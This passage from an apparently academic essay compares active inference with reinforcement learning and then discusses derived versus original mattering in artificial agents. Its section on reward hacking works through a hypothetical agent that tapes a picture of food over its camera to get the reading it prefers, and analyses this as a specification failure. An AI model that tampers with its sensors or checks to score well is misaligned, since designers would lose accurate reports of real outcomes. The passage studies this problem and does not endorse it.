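For example, suppose an agent has two possible outcomes, A and B, with preferred probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. One policy gives A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the other gives A for certain. Ambiguity is zero, as it was for the food agent.

The gamble's predicted outcomes match the preferences exactly, so its risk is 0. The sure outcome has a risk of ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. An active inference agent with a policy precision of 1 takes the gamble 59% of the time, even though it prefers A to B.

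A reward maximiser whose rewards are the log preferences, −0.36 for A and −1.20 for B, takes the sure outcome, because it gives −0.36 and the gamble gives −0.61 on average. Active inference adds the entropy of the predicted outcomes, which is 0.61 nats for the gamble and zero for the sure outcome. This raises the gamble's total to zero, above the sure outcome's −0.36, so an active inference agent takes the gamble.

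A larger β makes the preferences more peaked and shifts the balance:

| β | Preferred probability of A | Risk of the gamble | Risk of A for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

Raising β increases the gamble's shortfall in reward as measured in nats, and at a β of about 2.4 this shortfall outweighs the gamble's entropy and the ranking flips. For any finite β, another gamble whose outcome probabilities match the new preferences could still beat certainty. The agent agrees with the reward maximiser about every conceivable gamble only when β is infinite.

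According to Sajid and colleagues, a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an active inference agent tries to divide its time in proportion to its preferences. Whether that is desirable depends on what the designer meant by 0.7 and 0.3. For an agent that should vary its diet, the split could be the goal. If the numbers were only meant to show that A is better than B, the agent's preference for the gamble is an unintended effect of the notation. This difference doesn't separate the two fields exactly, because some reinforcement learning algorithms also match the states an agent visits to a target distribution, as Sajid and colleagues acknowledge.

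The disagreement disappears when every action has only one possible result. Entropy is then zero for all policies, and a policy's risk is minus the log preference of its outcome. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) proves that, in a deterministic environment, an agent with an infinite, discounted horizon minimises expected free energy by maximising reward, and vice versa, with log preference as the reward, even when β is not large.

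### When minimising expected free energy maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Neural Computation* in 2023, worked out the conditions for uncertain surroundings. They consider an agent with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps to plan. The agent already knows the transition probabilities and the reward function. They measure risk over states, and in the simplest case the agent sees its state directly, so there is no ambiguity. The score of a sequence of actions is then

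$$G = -\beta \times \text{expected reward} - \text{entropy of future states} + \text{constant}$$

As β grows without limit, the reward term dominates the entropy, and the sequence with the lowest G is one that maximises expected reward. If several sequences tie on reward, the agent chooses the one with the highest entropy, which the researchers interpret as keeping its options open.

A fixed sequence of actions can't respond to what happens along the way, so this result is weaker than it first appears. Reinforcement learning has a stricter standard, Bellman optimality, which requires the best action in every state the agent might reach. The usual active inference scheme meets it in the limit for one-step plans but not for longer ones.

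An agent that compares fixed action sequences can miss the best option because it ignores the possibility of choosing later moves based on what it observes. Suppose an agent makes two moves. If it first goes through door one, it enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Turning left earns a reward of 1 in the first room and 0 in the second, and turning right earns the reverse. If it goes through door two, it enters a room where either turn earns 0.6. An agent that compares fixed sequences calculates an expected reward of 0.5 for door one followed by either turn, so when β is large, it chooses door two and earns 0.6. But an agent that went through door one could look at the room and then choose the turn that earns 1.

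A newer scheme called sophisticated inference fixes this. It works backwards from the last step, scoring each action on the assumption that the agent will then choose the best action in whichever state it reaches. Da Costa and colleagues proved that in the limit this coincides with backward induction, a classical method for finding Bellman-optimal decisions, over any finite number of steps. The results also hold when the agent has to infer its state from observations, provided the inference is exact. Sophisticated inference generally uses approximate inference to save computation, and they say its success at maximising reward will depend on how good the approximation is.

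The infinite β in these theorems can be a long way from the values designers use. Recall the four states in a row, where an agent with a preferred probability of 0.97 on the goal rated an untried policy above the direct route. The direct route spends two steps in wrong states, and the untried policy predicts every state equally at each of three steps. If g is the gap in log preference between the goal and any other state, the direct route scores better only when 2g is less than 2.25g − 3 ln 4. That requires g to exceed about 16.6 nats, which makes the goal some 17 million times as probable as each of the others. The preference of 0.97 corresponds to a gap of 4.6 nats. It looks nearly certain but is nowhere near strong enough to make this agent behave like a reward maximiser. (The theorems themselves don't apply here, since they assume an agent that knows where its actions lead.)

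### What information is worth

Reinforcement learning has its own explanation for why an agent should gather information before it acts. When the state is hidden, the best possible (Bayes-optimal) planner takes account of how future observations will change its beliefs and choices. It checks a cue because the information will help it collect more reward. An active inference agent, by contrast, counts information gain in its score whether or not the information will be useful.

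Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, examined how close the second approach comes to the first by comparing the Bayes-optimal planner with two others. The naive planner maximises reward but plans as if it would receive no further observations, although it does update its beliefs when they arrive. In the T-shaped maze it has no reason to visit the cue, because it plans as if it could not use the cue's information. The expected free energy planner makes the same assumption about future observations but adds information gain to its reward, so it visits the cue.

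Wei derived an upper bound on how much reward each planner loses compared with the Bayes-optimal one. Both bounds share a first term. The second terms are

$$\text{naive: } K\,\frac{\delta R_{\max}}{1-\delta} \qquad\qquad \text{expected free energy: } K\left(\frac{\delta R_{\max}}{1-\delta} - 1\right)$$

where δ is the discount factor, by which each later reward shrinks, $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward, and K grows with the information that the best planner would gain. Wei concludes that expected free energy approximates the Bayes-optimal policy.

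The improvement can be slight. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a largest log preference of size 8, about what the hole has in the example with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the multiplier of K falls from 72 to 71. The limits are also worst-case, so a lower one doesn't guarantee better performance in any particular task. The proof further assumes that each step yields at least 2 nats of information for both planners. An observation with two possible values yields at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and reaching 2 nats takes at least eight values. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the cue in the maze, or any agent with fewer than eight possible observations. Wei regards the assumption as conservative, since in many environments the value of information soon drops to zero and all three planners then behave much alike.

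His other main assumption concerns the preferences. The designer has to make them strong enough that the reward an agent gains from learning something outweighs the information it no longer has left to gain. In his notation, an agent with preferences proportional to $e^{\lambda R}$ in effect maximises

$$\text{reward} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\text{information gain}$$

so λ plays the same part as β. If it is too small, the agent may go on gathering information at the expense of its task. For an ordinary reward maximiser, more certain beliefs are on average worth at least as much as less certain ones. Wei proved that this no longer has to hold once information gain enters the reward, because an agent that already knows everything has nothing left to learn.

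This problem is more acute in sophisticated inference, which already accounts for future observations when planning, as the Bayes-optimal planner does, and then adds an information-gain bonus. The bonus no longer makes up for a defect in planning, and Wei asks whether it could lead the agent to acquire too much information. Whether it does depends on the environment and on λ.

### A comparison on a frozen lake

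In 2019, Sajid and colleagues compared the two approaches on a modified version of FrozenLake, a standard test for reinforcement learning. The lake is a 3 by 3 grid with a Frisbee on one of two squares and a hole in the other. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one or after 15 steps, and reaching the Frisbee scores 100.

The active inference agent had log preferences of 4 for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole, so its preference distribution made the Frisbee $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as probable as the hole. A second version had no preferences. The researchers compared both with two Q-learning agents, which keep a running estimate of how good each action is in each state, and a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The Bayesian agent keeps probability distributions over how the lake works and where the reward is, samples 50 possible lakes from them, and averages the best plans.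 The researchers ran 200 trials of 500 episodes each. The Frisbee stayed in place in one condition and swapped places with the hole five times in the other.

| Agent | Average score, fixed Frisbee | Average score, moving Frisbee |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, random moves fading out | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
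| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The large gap in the right-hand column is weak evidence about preferences and rewards, because the designers had built a "context" variable into the active inference agent's model. The variable had one value for each of the two possible arrangements of the Frisbee and the hole. After a swap, the agent fell into the hole once, inferred that the context had changed and went to the other square in the next episode. The first swap lowered the reinforcement learning agents' scores for about 40 episodes. The Bayesian agent had particular trouble with later swaps, because new evidence had to outweigh all the evidence it had accumulated for the old location. Sajid and colleagues accept that a Bayesian agent with explicit beliefs about hidden contexts might perform as well as theirs, and leave that comparison to future research.

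The agent without preferences reached the Frisbee about half the time. The Frisbee and the hole are equally good to it, because finding either one reveals where the other is. Once it knows the arrangement, it has nothing left to find out, and Sajid and colleagues expect its behaviour to lose its purpose over time. The information gain in its score makes it curious, but only preferences would make it favour the Frisbee over the hole.

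A further experiment tested the translation directly by varying the rewards for the Frisbee, the hole and the ordinary squares and converting each set into preferences. A reward of −100 became a log preference of −ln 5, or about −1.6. The researchers averaged the results over 100 agents and 100 episodes, with the Frisbee in a fixed place.

| Reward for Frisbee / hole / other squares | Q-learning | Bayesian reinforcement learning | Active inference |
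|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / −100 / 0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| 100 / −100 / −10 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| 100 / 0 / −10 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| 0 / −100 / 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.0 | 39.9 | 44.0 |

Whenever the Frisbee carried a reward, the Bayesian agent and the active inference agent scored within half a point of each other. The equivalence results predict something like this, because moves on this lake almost always succeed and the score clearly shows what the agent has found. A lake with slippery ice, where the agent often slides off course, would be a better place to look for differences.

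With no rewards or preferences, active inference scored 44.0 here and 50.0 in the first experiment. Its episodes lasted 8.7 moves on average, so some probably ran out of time before the agent reached either square. The Q-learning agent went round in circles, but the Bayesian agent wandered as the active inference agent did and scored 39.9, which makes it hard to argue that only active inference can produce undirected exploration.

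According to *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), active inference still often performs about as well as classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks, and most practical active inference agents still depend on a learned model of the world and explicit planning. When an active inference system performs better, as the Fetch robot did, hand-tuning and extra information may explain the difference.

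### Does value belong to the agent or to the environment?

Sajid and colleagues argue that reward in reinforcement learning is a signal from the environment, but in active inference it is one more observation, which an agent may or may not prefer, so how rewarding an outcome is there depends on the agent observing it. In *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) make the same contrast from an engineer's point of view, arguing that each reinforcement learning environment has to provide its own reward signal, whereas an active inference agent would pursue its preferences in any environment.

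Active inference software generally specifies preferences in the agent. On the frozen lake, for example, the agents with and without preferences faced the same environment and differed in C, which encodes the preferences. In reinforcement learning, the environment's code usually returns the reward, so a researcher who wants the agent to pursue something else changes that code.

Replacing a reward function with a preference distribution arguably only relabels the designer's choice. Somebody still chose the values 4 and −4 for the lake, which Sajid and colleagues describe as a replacement for an explicit reward function. Torresan and colleagues go further and say that specifying preferences effectively amounts to designing a reward function. Da Costa and colleagues count it as an advantage of active inference that its goals are explicit priors, which "are specified by the user". The same objection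 applies to simulations that use a benchmark's reward signal as the preferred observation, since the benchmark's author decides what to reward.

This contrast also oversimplifies where reinforcement learning places reward. In their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto accept that animals and robots presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies. They still treat the computation as external to the agent, because it defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Their boundary between agent and environment marks what the agent controls, so parts of a robot's own body can fall outside the agent. By this criterion, a hand-specified C is also external, since the agent on the lake cannot change the values of 4 and −4.

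Some reinforcement learning rewards depend more strongly on the agent. Wei describes a family of problems in which the reward is a function of the agent's beliefs, such as a reward for being less uncertain about the layout of an area. Two agents in the same place would then receive different rewards because they know different things. Other researchers let agents learn their rewards or let simulated evolution shape them. None of these approaches requires a preference distribution.

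Sajid and colleagues also argue that explaining behaviour by reward is circular. A person goes to the café because coffee is rewarding, and coffee counts as rewarding because the person goes to the café for it. Prior preferences are supposed to avoid this circularity by describing how the agent expects itself to behave, but it is hard to see how they do. If the evidence for a preference is the behaviour, "she goes because she expects to be having coffee" is no more informative than "she goes because coffee is rewarding". If the preference is specified independently of the behaviour, as in a line of code, it explains something, but a reward specified in advance explains it equally well.

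Watching what agents do cannot settle whether they act on rewards or on prior beliefs. Wei cites the complete class theorem from decision theory, under which any combination of a reward function and choices is Bayes-optimal for some prior beliefs. An observer who sees an agent walk to the Frisbee could therefore explain this by a reward for Frisbees or by the agent's belief that it is the kind of agent that finds Frisbees. The claim that value lies in the agent is convincing as a statement about where the numbers are stored, but it gives no reason to think that a number matters more to the agent when it is stored inside than when it arrives from outside.

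### When the designer writes the wrong preferences

Reinforcement learning agents sometimes earn a high reward in ways their designers didn't want, usually because the reward function captures the designer's intention imperfectly. This is called reward hacking. Sajid and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by asking whether an agent controlling a thermostat should get a reward only for turning on the heating in winter. They say that active inference bypasses the problem by replacing the reward function with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes. According to *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), the approach has a similar advantage in robotics, where engineers don't need a separate layer for designing rewards because the preferences are part of the generative model.

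A preference for a room at 20 degrees and a reward for a room at 20 degrees both avoid the trouble with the heating, because each specifies a result and leaves the means open. The equivalence results count against preferences being generally immune to such problems. Under the conditions that Da Costa and colleagues set out, if a flawed reward function makes some unwanted behaviour optimal, its translation into preferences makes the same behaviour optimal once β is large enough.

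In the frozen lake task, when the designers penalised the hole and gave no reward for the Frisbee, all three kinds of agent scored zero. They stayed away from both squares until time ran out. Sajid and colleagues explain that the belief-based agents treated either square as a possible hole and had no reason to seek out the Frisbee. Penalising only the hole described the designers' goal poorly, and it failed in the same way as a reward and as a preference.

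In active inference, designers can also go wrong in setting the strength of a preference. Suppose the same agent doesn't know which of two squares has the hole, and it plans one step ahead. If it steps onto one of them, it falls in with probability 0.5. With a log preference of −1.6 for the hole, the expected penalty is 0.80 nats. The agent would also find out where everything is, but that information is worth only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so it stays away. With a log preference of −1, the expected penalty would be 0.50 nats and the agent would step onto the square to find out. (Over longer plans the penalty is larger, because the agent can't get out of the hole.) The agent disprefers holes in both cases, but with the weaker preference it risks falling in to gain information. A pure reward maximiser has no such threshold between avoiding the hole and exploring.

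Preference distributions have the advantage that their probabilities must sum to one, which rules out some unbounded rewards. For example, a designer can reward an agent with one point for every object it collects and set no upper limit. No preference distribution corresponds to this reward, because the softmax terms $e^{\beta n}$ grow with the number of objects n and their sum is infinite. To write a preference, the designer has to set a maximum or let the probabilities tail off. This prevents an unlimited preference for more objects, but the designer can still choose a bad limit, and below it the distribution can favour more objects just as strongly as the reward did.

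The hardest case for preferences over observations is a change to the sensor, because an agent with such preferences scores policies by the readings it expects, however those readings are produced. Suppose the food agent detects food with a camera and, besides its two ordinary policies, can tape a picture of food over the lens. The camera will then register food with certainty, so taping the lens gets the same score as a sure supply of food did. With a gap of 2 in log preference, the agent still prefers the policy that finds real food nine times in ten, but with a gap of 4 it prefers to tape the lens.

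The ambiguity term in one form of expected free energy does not discourage the agent from taping a picture to its camera, because a taped camera is perfectly predictable. The information gain term in the other form discourages it a little, because the agent can learn about food from the camera only while the lens is clear. This adds 0.325 nats to the honest policy's score however strong the preference is, so a strong enough preference outweighs it. Even with the weaker preference, the agent leaves the lens clear only because it has good honest options. If its best alternative were the policy that finds food two times in ten, it would tape the lens.

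Da Costa and colleagues provide the formula that explains the failure, though they introduce it for a different purpose. They write risk over states as risk over observations plus a correction:

$$\text{risk over states} = \text{risk over observations} + \mathbb{E}_{Q(o)}\big[D_{KL}[Q(s\mid o)\,\|\,P(s\mid o)]\big]$$

The correction compares what the agent would infer from a reading with what that reading means in the preference model. If the agent is assumed to infer its states accurately, the correction is about zero, and a designer can write preferences over rewarding observations alone. Tampering breaks the assumption that a reading keeps its usual meaning. When the lens is covered, the agent knows this, but in the preference model a report of food still means food.

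A designer can respond by specifying preferences over states. Suppose the model has three states, with preferred probabilities of 0.87 for food, 0.12 for no food and 0.01 for a covered lens. Taping the lens now has a risk of ln 100, or 4.61 nats, with 0.13 from the reading and 4.48 from the correction. The honest policy has a risk of about 0.01, so the agent leaves the camera alone.

This works because the designer included covered lenses in the model. If the model has only "food" and "no food", the agent will interpret the taped-over camera's output as food, and covering the lens will again look like an excellent policy. The same holds for a reinforcement learning agent whose reward depends on its beliefs about the state. The frozen lake couldn't expose this problem in either kind of agent, because its designers supplied only four actions, all movements, none of which could alter the score.

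## What "derived" and "original" mean when something matters to an agent

An agent that tapes a picture of food over its camera gets the reading it prefers, but its designer counts this as a failure. If it is a failure only for the designer, food may never have mattered to the agent. Philosophers express this suspicion by calling such mattering "derived" rather than "original". They first drew this distinction for meaning, and it works differently for mattering.

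### From meaning to mattering

Beliefs and books have what philosophers call intentionality, which Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) defines as aboutness. A belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but an iceberg is not about anything.

The word "iceberg" on a page is about icebergs because people use it that way, but a thought about icebergs doesn't seem to depend on anyone's use. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, used this difference to state an objection to the idea that a computer could understand anything. According to the objection, a computer's symbols mean only what people take them to mean, so their intentionality, or aboutness, is like that of smoke signals, "essentially borrowed, hence derivative". Genuine understanding would need original intentionality, which a thing has in its own right.

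Haugeland was not convinced by the objection. He replied that a book pays no attention to what is written in it, but a perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and change them when it met counter-evidence. That would suggest that the opinions were the robot's own.

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, separates three cases. Intrinsic intentionality belongs to real mental states, such as his own desire for a cold beer. Derived intentionality belongs to sentences, maps and pictures, and comes from people's uses of them or attitudes towards them. As-if intentionality is only a manner of speaking, as when someone says a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the earth. The definition of "derived" concerns use, not causes. An advertisement could have caused Searle's desire for a beer, and the desire would still be intrinsic.

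Derived meaning is real meaning. A map of California represents California, even though people gave it that role. Mattering is harder to pass on, because whatever matters has to matter to someone. If a shopping list has "milk" on it, the word means milk, but milk matters to the shopper, not to the list.

"Derived salience" can therefore describe two different situations. In one, an outcome matters to a person, and a device such as the shopping list merely helps to bring it about. In the other, an outcome comes to matter to an agent because of what somebody else did, as when a pupil starts to care about neat handwriting because a teacher cares about it. The pupil's concern is real, even though it has an outside source. If the food agent is like the shopping list, food has no salience for it, and in Searle's terms the agent only behaves as if it wanted food.

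Having something to lose is also close to the heart of the question of whether anything matters to a system, but it is a disputed extra condition for meaning. Haugeland lists caring separately from original intentionality, as another thing that critics say computers lack. Their intuition is that a system can't really mean anything unless it has a stake in what it says, although a road sign means something without having a stake in the traffic.

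### Four things "derived" can mean

Derived salience is salience that something has for a system only because of another agent's purposes. "Because of" is vague, and people who call an artificial agent's preference derived may have any of four things in mind:

- Origin: someone else caused the agent to have the preference.
- Standard: whether the preference is a good one depends on someone else's interest.
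- Fixity: the agent cannot revise the preference.
- No stake: nothing happens to the agent if the preference goes unsatisfied.

Written-in preferences usually have all four features, which makes the features easy to confuse. Each can occur alone, as four human examples show.

A father teaches his daughter to love the violin. As an adult she plays for her own pleasure, could give it up, and is miserable when an injury stops her from playing. Her preference came from her father, but it is otherwise her own.

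A woman volunteers to manage an orphan's inheritance and comes to prefer safe investments. Nobody talked her into this, she can change her mind, and she is liable for careless losses. Her preference is good only if it serves the child. Because that standard lies outside her, she could get exactly the investments she wanted and still have wanted the wrong ones.

Thirst is an example of fixity alone. No other person gives someone thirst, it serves the thirsty person's own interest, and ignoring it is fatal, but nobody can decide to stop being thirsty. (This leaves aside the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that evolution makes human purposes derived too.)

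Finally, a man hopes that there is life in some distant galaxy. He came up with this hope himself, he can drop it, and it serves nobody else's interest. Whether there is life there will never affect him, because he will never find out.

Only origin and standard involve another agent. Fixity and the lack of a stake describe the agent on its own, and would be the same if its preferences had arisen by chance. They bear on the separate question of whether anything matters to the agent at all.

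### Functions that come from history

The standard sense raises the question of where a preference gets its standard. Machines and organs do many things, but only some of these are what they are for. A washing machine is for cleaning clothes, though it also rattles the dishes in the cupboard. Ruth Millikan, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, explains the difference by history. An item's "proper functions" depend on how it came to exist, regardless of what it can do now.

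Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives two routes by which an item can acquire a proper function. Roughly, an item has the function F if it meets either of these conditions:

- It is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did F.
- It is the product of a device that itself has F as a proper function and normally achieves F by producing items of this kind.

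A heart meets the copying condition. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce, and this is part of why hearts exist now. A diseased heart that can't pump has the same history, so pumping is still its function. The account thus explains how something can fail to perform its function.

In *Biofunctions*, Millikan (2021) compares this notion with the philosopher Robert Cummins's, on which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some ability of a larger system. Clouds have a function of this kind in the rain cycle because they produce the rain that refills the rivers. But clouds are not for anything, and a cloud that drops no rain has not malfunctioned. A part's function in Cummins's sense also depends on which ability the investigator wants to explain. His notion can describe how a preference distribution steers a robot, but it provides no standard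 by which the distribution could be wrong.

Some functions are relational. The mechanism that colours a chameleon's skin has the function of matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. On a brown branch, this gives it the temporary function of turning the skin brown. Learning works similarly. A young sea otter learns to eat what its mother eats. If she eats sea urchins, the otter's learning mechanism produces a state whose function is to get it to collect and eat sea urchins. If she eats abalone, the state has a different function. Millikan calls this a derived proper function because it comes from the mechanism that produced the state.

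Artifacts get functions by the same route. According to Millikan's *Naturalizing Intentionality* (2014), every artifact made for a purpose has that purpose as one of its proper functions. An artifact can also have functions from another source, and these can conflict with its maker's purpose. For example, a liar's words have the function of deceiving, which comes from the speaker's purpose, but the sentence form also has the function of producing true beliefs, which comes from the history of the language.

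In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff says that a product has an effect as its derived function if three conditions hold: the producer's own functions include both making the product and bringing about the effect, the producer brings about the effect by first making the product, and it made this product in something like the normal way.

The robot arm at Keio University, whose goal was a photograph, fits these conditions. Suppose an operator wants a ball on the dish. Millikan holds that a proper function of a conscious intention is to bring about what is intended, so the function of the operator's intention is to get the ball onto the dish. It does this by leading the operator to take a photograph and load it into the arm. The photograph's derived function is therefore to get the ball onto the dish.

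Now suppose the operator wants the ball in the pot but photographs the dish by mistake. The arm moves the ball to the dish and matches its preferred image perfectly. Millikan points out that a producer working under abnormal conditions sometimes makes something that can't do its job. The photograph seems to be such a product, since its function is to get the ball into the pot and it can't do that. Roloff notes that the definition leaves open how close to normal the production has to be, so it isn't certain that the photograph has this function. If it does, the arm's preference can be mistaken even when the arm satisfies it, and the standard for judging the preference is the operator's purpose.

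In Millikan's sense, however, a derived function need not come from another agent's purposes. The otter's taste for sea urchins has a derived function, and so, on this account, do explicit human purposes, which come from general mechanisms for learning and reasoning. Having a derived function therefore can't show that an outcome matters only to somebody else. The arm differs from the otter because another agent's intention produced its goal, whereas the otter's own learning mechanism produced its taste.

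A proper function also doesn't have to be good for whoever has it. Millikan says that proper functions involve no evaluative norms, and she gives the example of grey squirrels, which run in zigzags when they flee. Zigzagging works well against a heavier predator but badly against a car, and on a busy road it may kill more squirrels than it saves. Its function is still escape, because that is why squirrels inherited it. An investigator can therefore learn from a preference's history what it is for without learning whether satisfying it matters to the agent.

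Other philosophers accept a historical approach but dispute how it treats human purposes. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, rejects the common view that an artifact's function depends on its maker's intentions and extends the historical model of biological function to artifacts. This could matter for robots. If engineers copy preference values from one robot to the next because those values worked, they have a history of copying and success that no single engineer intended. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, adds the condition that an item's effect must contribute to a goal, so that one analysis covers functions that come from evolution or from human intention.

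*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) objects to Millikan's account of intentions. Even if intentions and the brain mechanisms behind them have proper functions, it doesn't follow that intentions are purposeful only because of those functions. A person's intention explains an action directly, while evolution explains why the person has a brain that can form intentions. The objection seems sound for people, since we can see that someone went to the shop to buy milk without knowing how the brain evolved. Whether it extends to an artificial agent depends on whether that agent has intentions, and writing numbers into C doesn't settle this.

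### Five test cases

The four senses give different verdicts on the same cases, and a historical account of function sometimes gives another.

A householder sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, which is the right setting only if it keeps the household comfortable. The thermostat can't change the setting, and a cold room does it no harm. Its preference, if it has one, is derived in all four senses.

Suppose that chemists assemble a bacterium molecule by molecule and that it swims towards sugar. They caused the tendency, and the bacterium can't reconsider it. But it needs food to survive, whatever the chemists want. On Millikan's account, the tendency's function depends on how the chemists made the bacterium. If they copied a living species, the bacterium probably inherits its functions from that species, since earlier bacteria fed themselves in this way. If they invented the mechanism for a purpose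 of their own, serving that purpose is one of its functions. A bacterium built to clean up spilled oil would then have the function of cleaning up oil for its makers, while still needing to keep itself alive.

In another example, a surgeon who owns shares in a drinks company secretly implants in a patient a craving for the company's cola. The craving comes entirely from the surgeon, and it succeeds by the surgeon's standard if sales rise. It can also succeed or fail by the patient's own standard, because she wants the drink and suffers without it. She can notice the craving, ask where it came from and try to get rid of it, although a strong enough implant could prevent this.

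The craving's function depends on how the surgeon produced it. Roloff argues that when drugs hijack an animal's learning mechanisms, the resulting states still have derived functions. So if the surgeon used a drug to teach the patient the craving, the craving would get a function from her own learning mechanisms. If the surgeon rewired her brain directly, the craving's only derived function might come from the surgeon's plan. She would crave the cola just as much either way, so it is hard to believe that the source of the function settles whether the cola matters to her.

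In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. If Swampman wants coffee, nobody gave him the desire and it serves nobody else's interest. He can give up coffee as easily as Davidson could, but he will die if he drinks nothing at all.

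Swampman's desire is not derived in any of the four senses, but that doesn't make it original. According to Davidson, Swampman has no thoughts, because he has no history of contact with the things his thoughts would be about. Millikan denies that an accidental double's parts have functions. Its heart is not for pumping, and its scratching is not for relieving an itch. She compares the double to fool's gold, which looks like gold.

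Neither position rules out artificial agents. Davidson adds that an object created by accident or by art could think, once it had acquired the right causal history. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor, 1998) proposes a looser historical account on which Swampman's states come to have content. Millikan defends her definition as a theory of what functions are in the actual world, where nothing as complex as a person has ever appeared by accident. This defence is reasonable for a theory of function but less persuasive about what matters to an agent, because a thirsty Swampman would be as badly off as any other thirsty person.

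The operator of the Keio robot arm supplies its goal as a photograph, and the operator's purpose determines whether the photograph is the right one. The arm cannot replace the photograph, and it runs as before whether or not the ball reaches the dish.

| Preference | Someone else caused it | Someone else's interest sets its standard | Agent cannot revise it | Nothing happens to the agent if it goes unsatisfied |
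|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: 20 degrees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory bacterium: sugar | Yes | No, unless its makers built it for a job | Yes | No |
| Patient: implanted craving for cola | Yes | Partly | No, unless the implant prevents it | No |
| Swampman: coffee | No | No | No | No |
| Robot arm: ball on the dish | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means the preference is derived in that sense. The arm and the thermostat have the same answers in the table, though the arm predicts the results of 64 possible actions and the thermostat only compares a temperature with a number.

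### Which sense the dispute turns on

Origin is the easiest sense of "derived" to cite against an artificial agent, since one only has to point out that somebody typed in the numbers. But origin alone doesn't show that nothing matters to the agent. Someone else caused the patient's craving too, and the cola still matters to her. Parents and teachers also shape most people's tastes.

A fixed goal can also matter to an agent, since thirst is fixed and water matters to thirsty people. But whether a goal is fixed does bear on whether it expresses the agent's own judgement, which was Haugeland's point about a robot that revises its opinions. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies his early work to large language models and makes a related argument, that nothing can understand language without care and the ability to take responsibility, or what Haugeland called "giving a damn". Taking responsibility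 for a goal presumably requires being able to change it, but it also requires caring whether it was wrong, so on this view the agent must also have something at stake.

The dispute over artificial agents is therefore mainly about standard and stake, and which of the two is decisive depends on who is arguing. Philosophers who explain purposes by history care most about the standard. They can say that a written-in preference really is for something but gets this purpose from the designer. Searle's definition of "derived" also concerns the standard, since it refers to other people's uses and attitudes. But Searle would ask for more than a change of standard, because he holds that nothing can be fully understood as mental apart from its relation to consciousness, which none of the four senses mentions.

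Enactivists hold that things matter to living beings because those beings have to keep themselves going. On their view, the decisive difference between the bacterium and the robot in the table is that the bacterium has a stake, whatever the chemists intended. The man who hopes for life in a distant galaxy might seem to be a counterexample, since something matters to him although nothing will happen to him either way. An enactivist can reply that the condition applies to the whole agent and not to each preference, and that only a creature with something to lose can form idle hopes. The reply is plausible, but if an agent with a stake in one thing can care about others that don't affect it, then a robot that had to maintain itself might also come to care about a goal that somebody wrote in.

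Supporters of active inference often argue about a different question. Sajid and colleagues locate value in the agent, which leaves all four columns unchanged. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, base the difference between simple and genuine goal-directedness on the agent's generative model. A thermostat corrects deviations as they occur. A genuine agent, in their sense, has a model with enough temporal depth to predict the results of possible actions, and it chooses among those actions by expected free energy. Its goals are future states that may or may not come about. Beni and Friston also cite an argument that a heat-seeking missile's purposiveness is intrinsic and doesn't depend on its designer's conscious intentions.

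Unlike the table, this criterion separates the arm from the thermostat, although Beni and Friston apply it to self-organising systems, and a robot arm probably isn't one. It also doesn't depend on who set the goal or what the agent loses by failing. If engineers gave the arm a model that predicted a minute ahead instead of ten seconds, the arm would be more of an agent by this measure, but it would still lose nothing if the ball stayed in the pan.

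## The argument that written-in preferences give only derived salience

Critics of artificial agency can turn the case of the robot arm into a general argument about agents with hand-specified preferences:

1. An agent's preference distribution fixes what matters to it.
2. The designer's purposes fix that distribution, and the agent has nothing at stake in it.
3. Salience that comes about in this way is derived.

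It follows that if anything matters to such an agent, it matters only in a derived way. The argument relies mainly on two senses of "derived", standard and stake. It needs both halves of the premise about designers, because another agent's purposes can contribute to salience without being its only source. If a doctor orders a dehydrated patient to drink, the doctor's purpose gives the patient a reason to drink, but water would matter to the patient anyway. The clause about having nothing at stake rules out such cases.

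### Curiosity and control without preferences

On the frozen lake, the agent without preferences still explored until it knew where the Frisbee was. If being worth attending to is a kind of salience, unexplored squares were salient to that agent, though nobody had written them into the preference distribution, C. So C doesn't seem to determine everything that matters.

But curiosity provides very little salience. That agent had no preference between the hole and the Frisbee, and it lost interest in a square once it knew what was there, whereas a birdwatcher still cares about kestrels after learning to recognise them.

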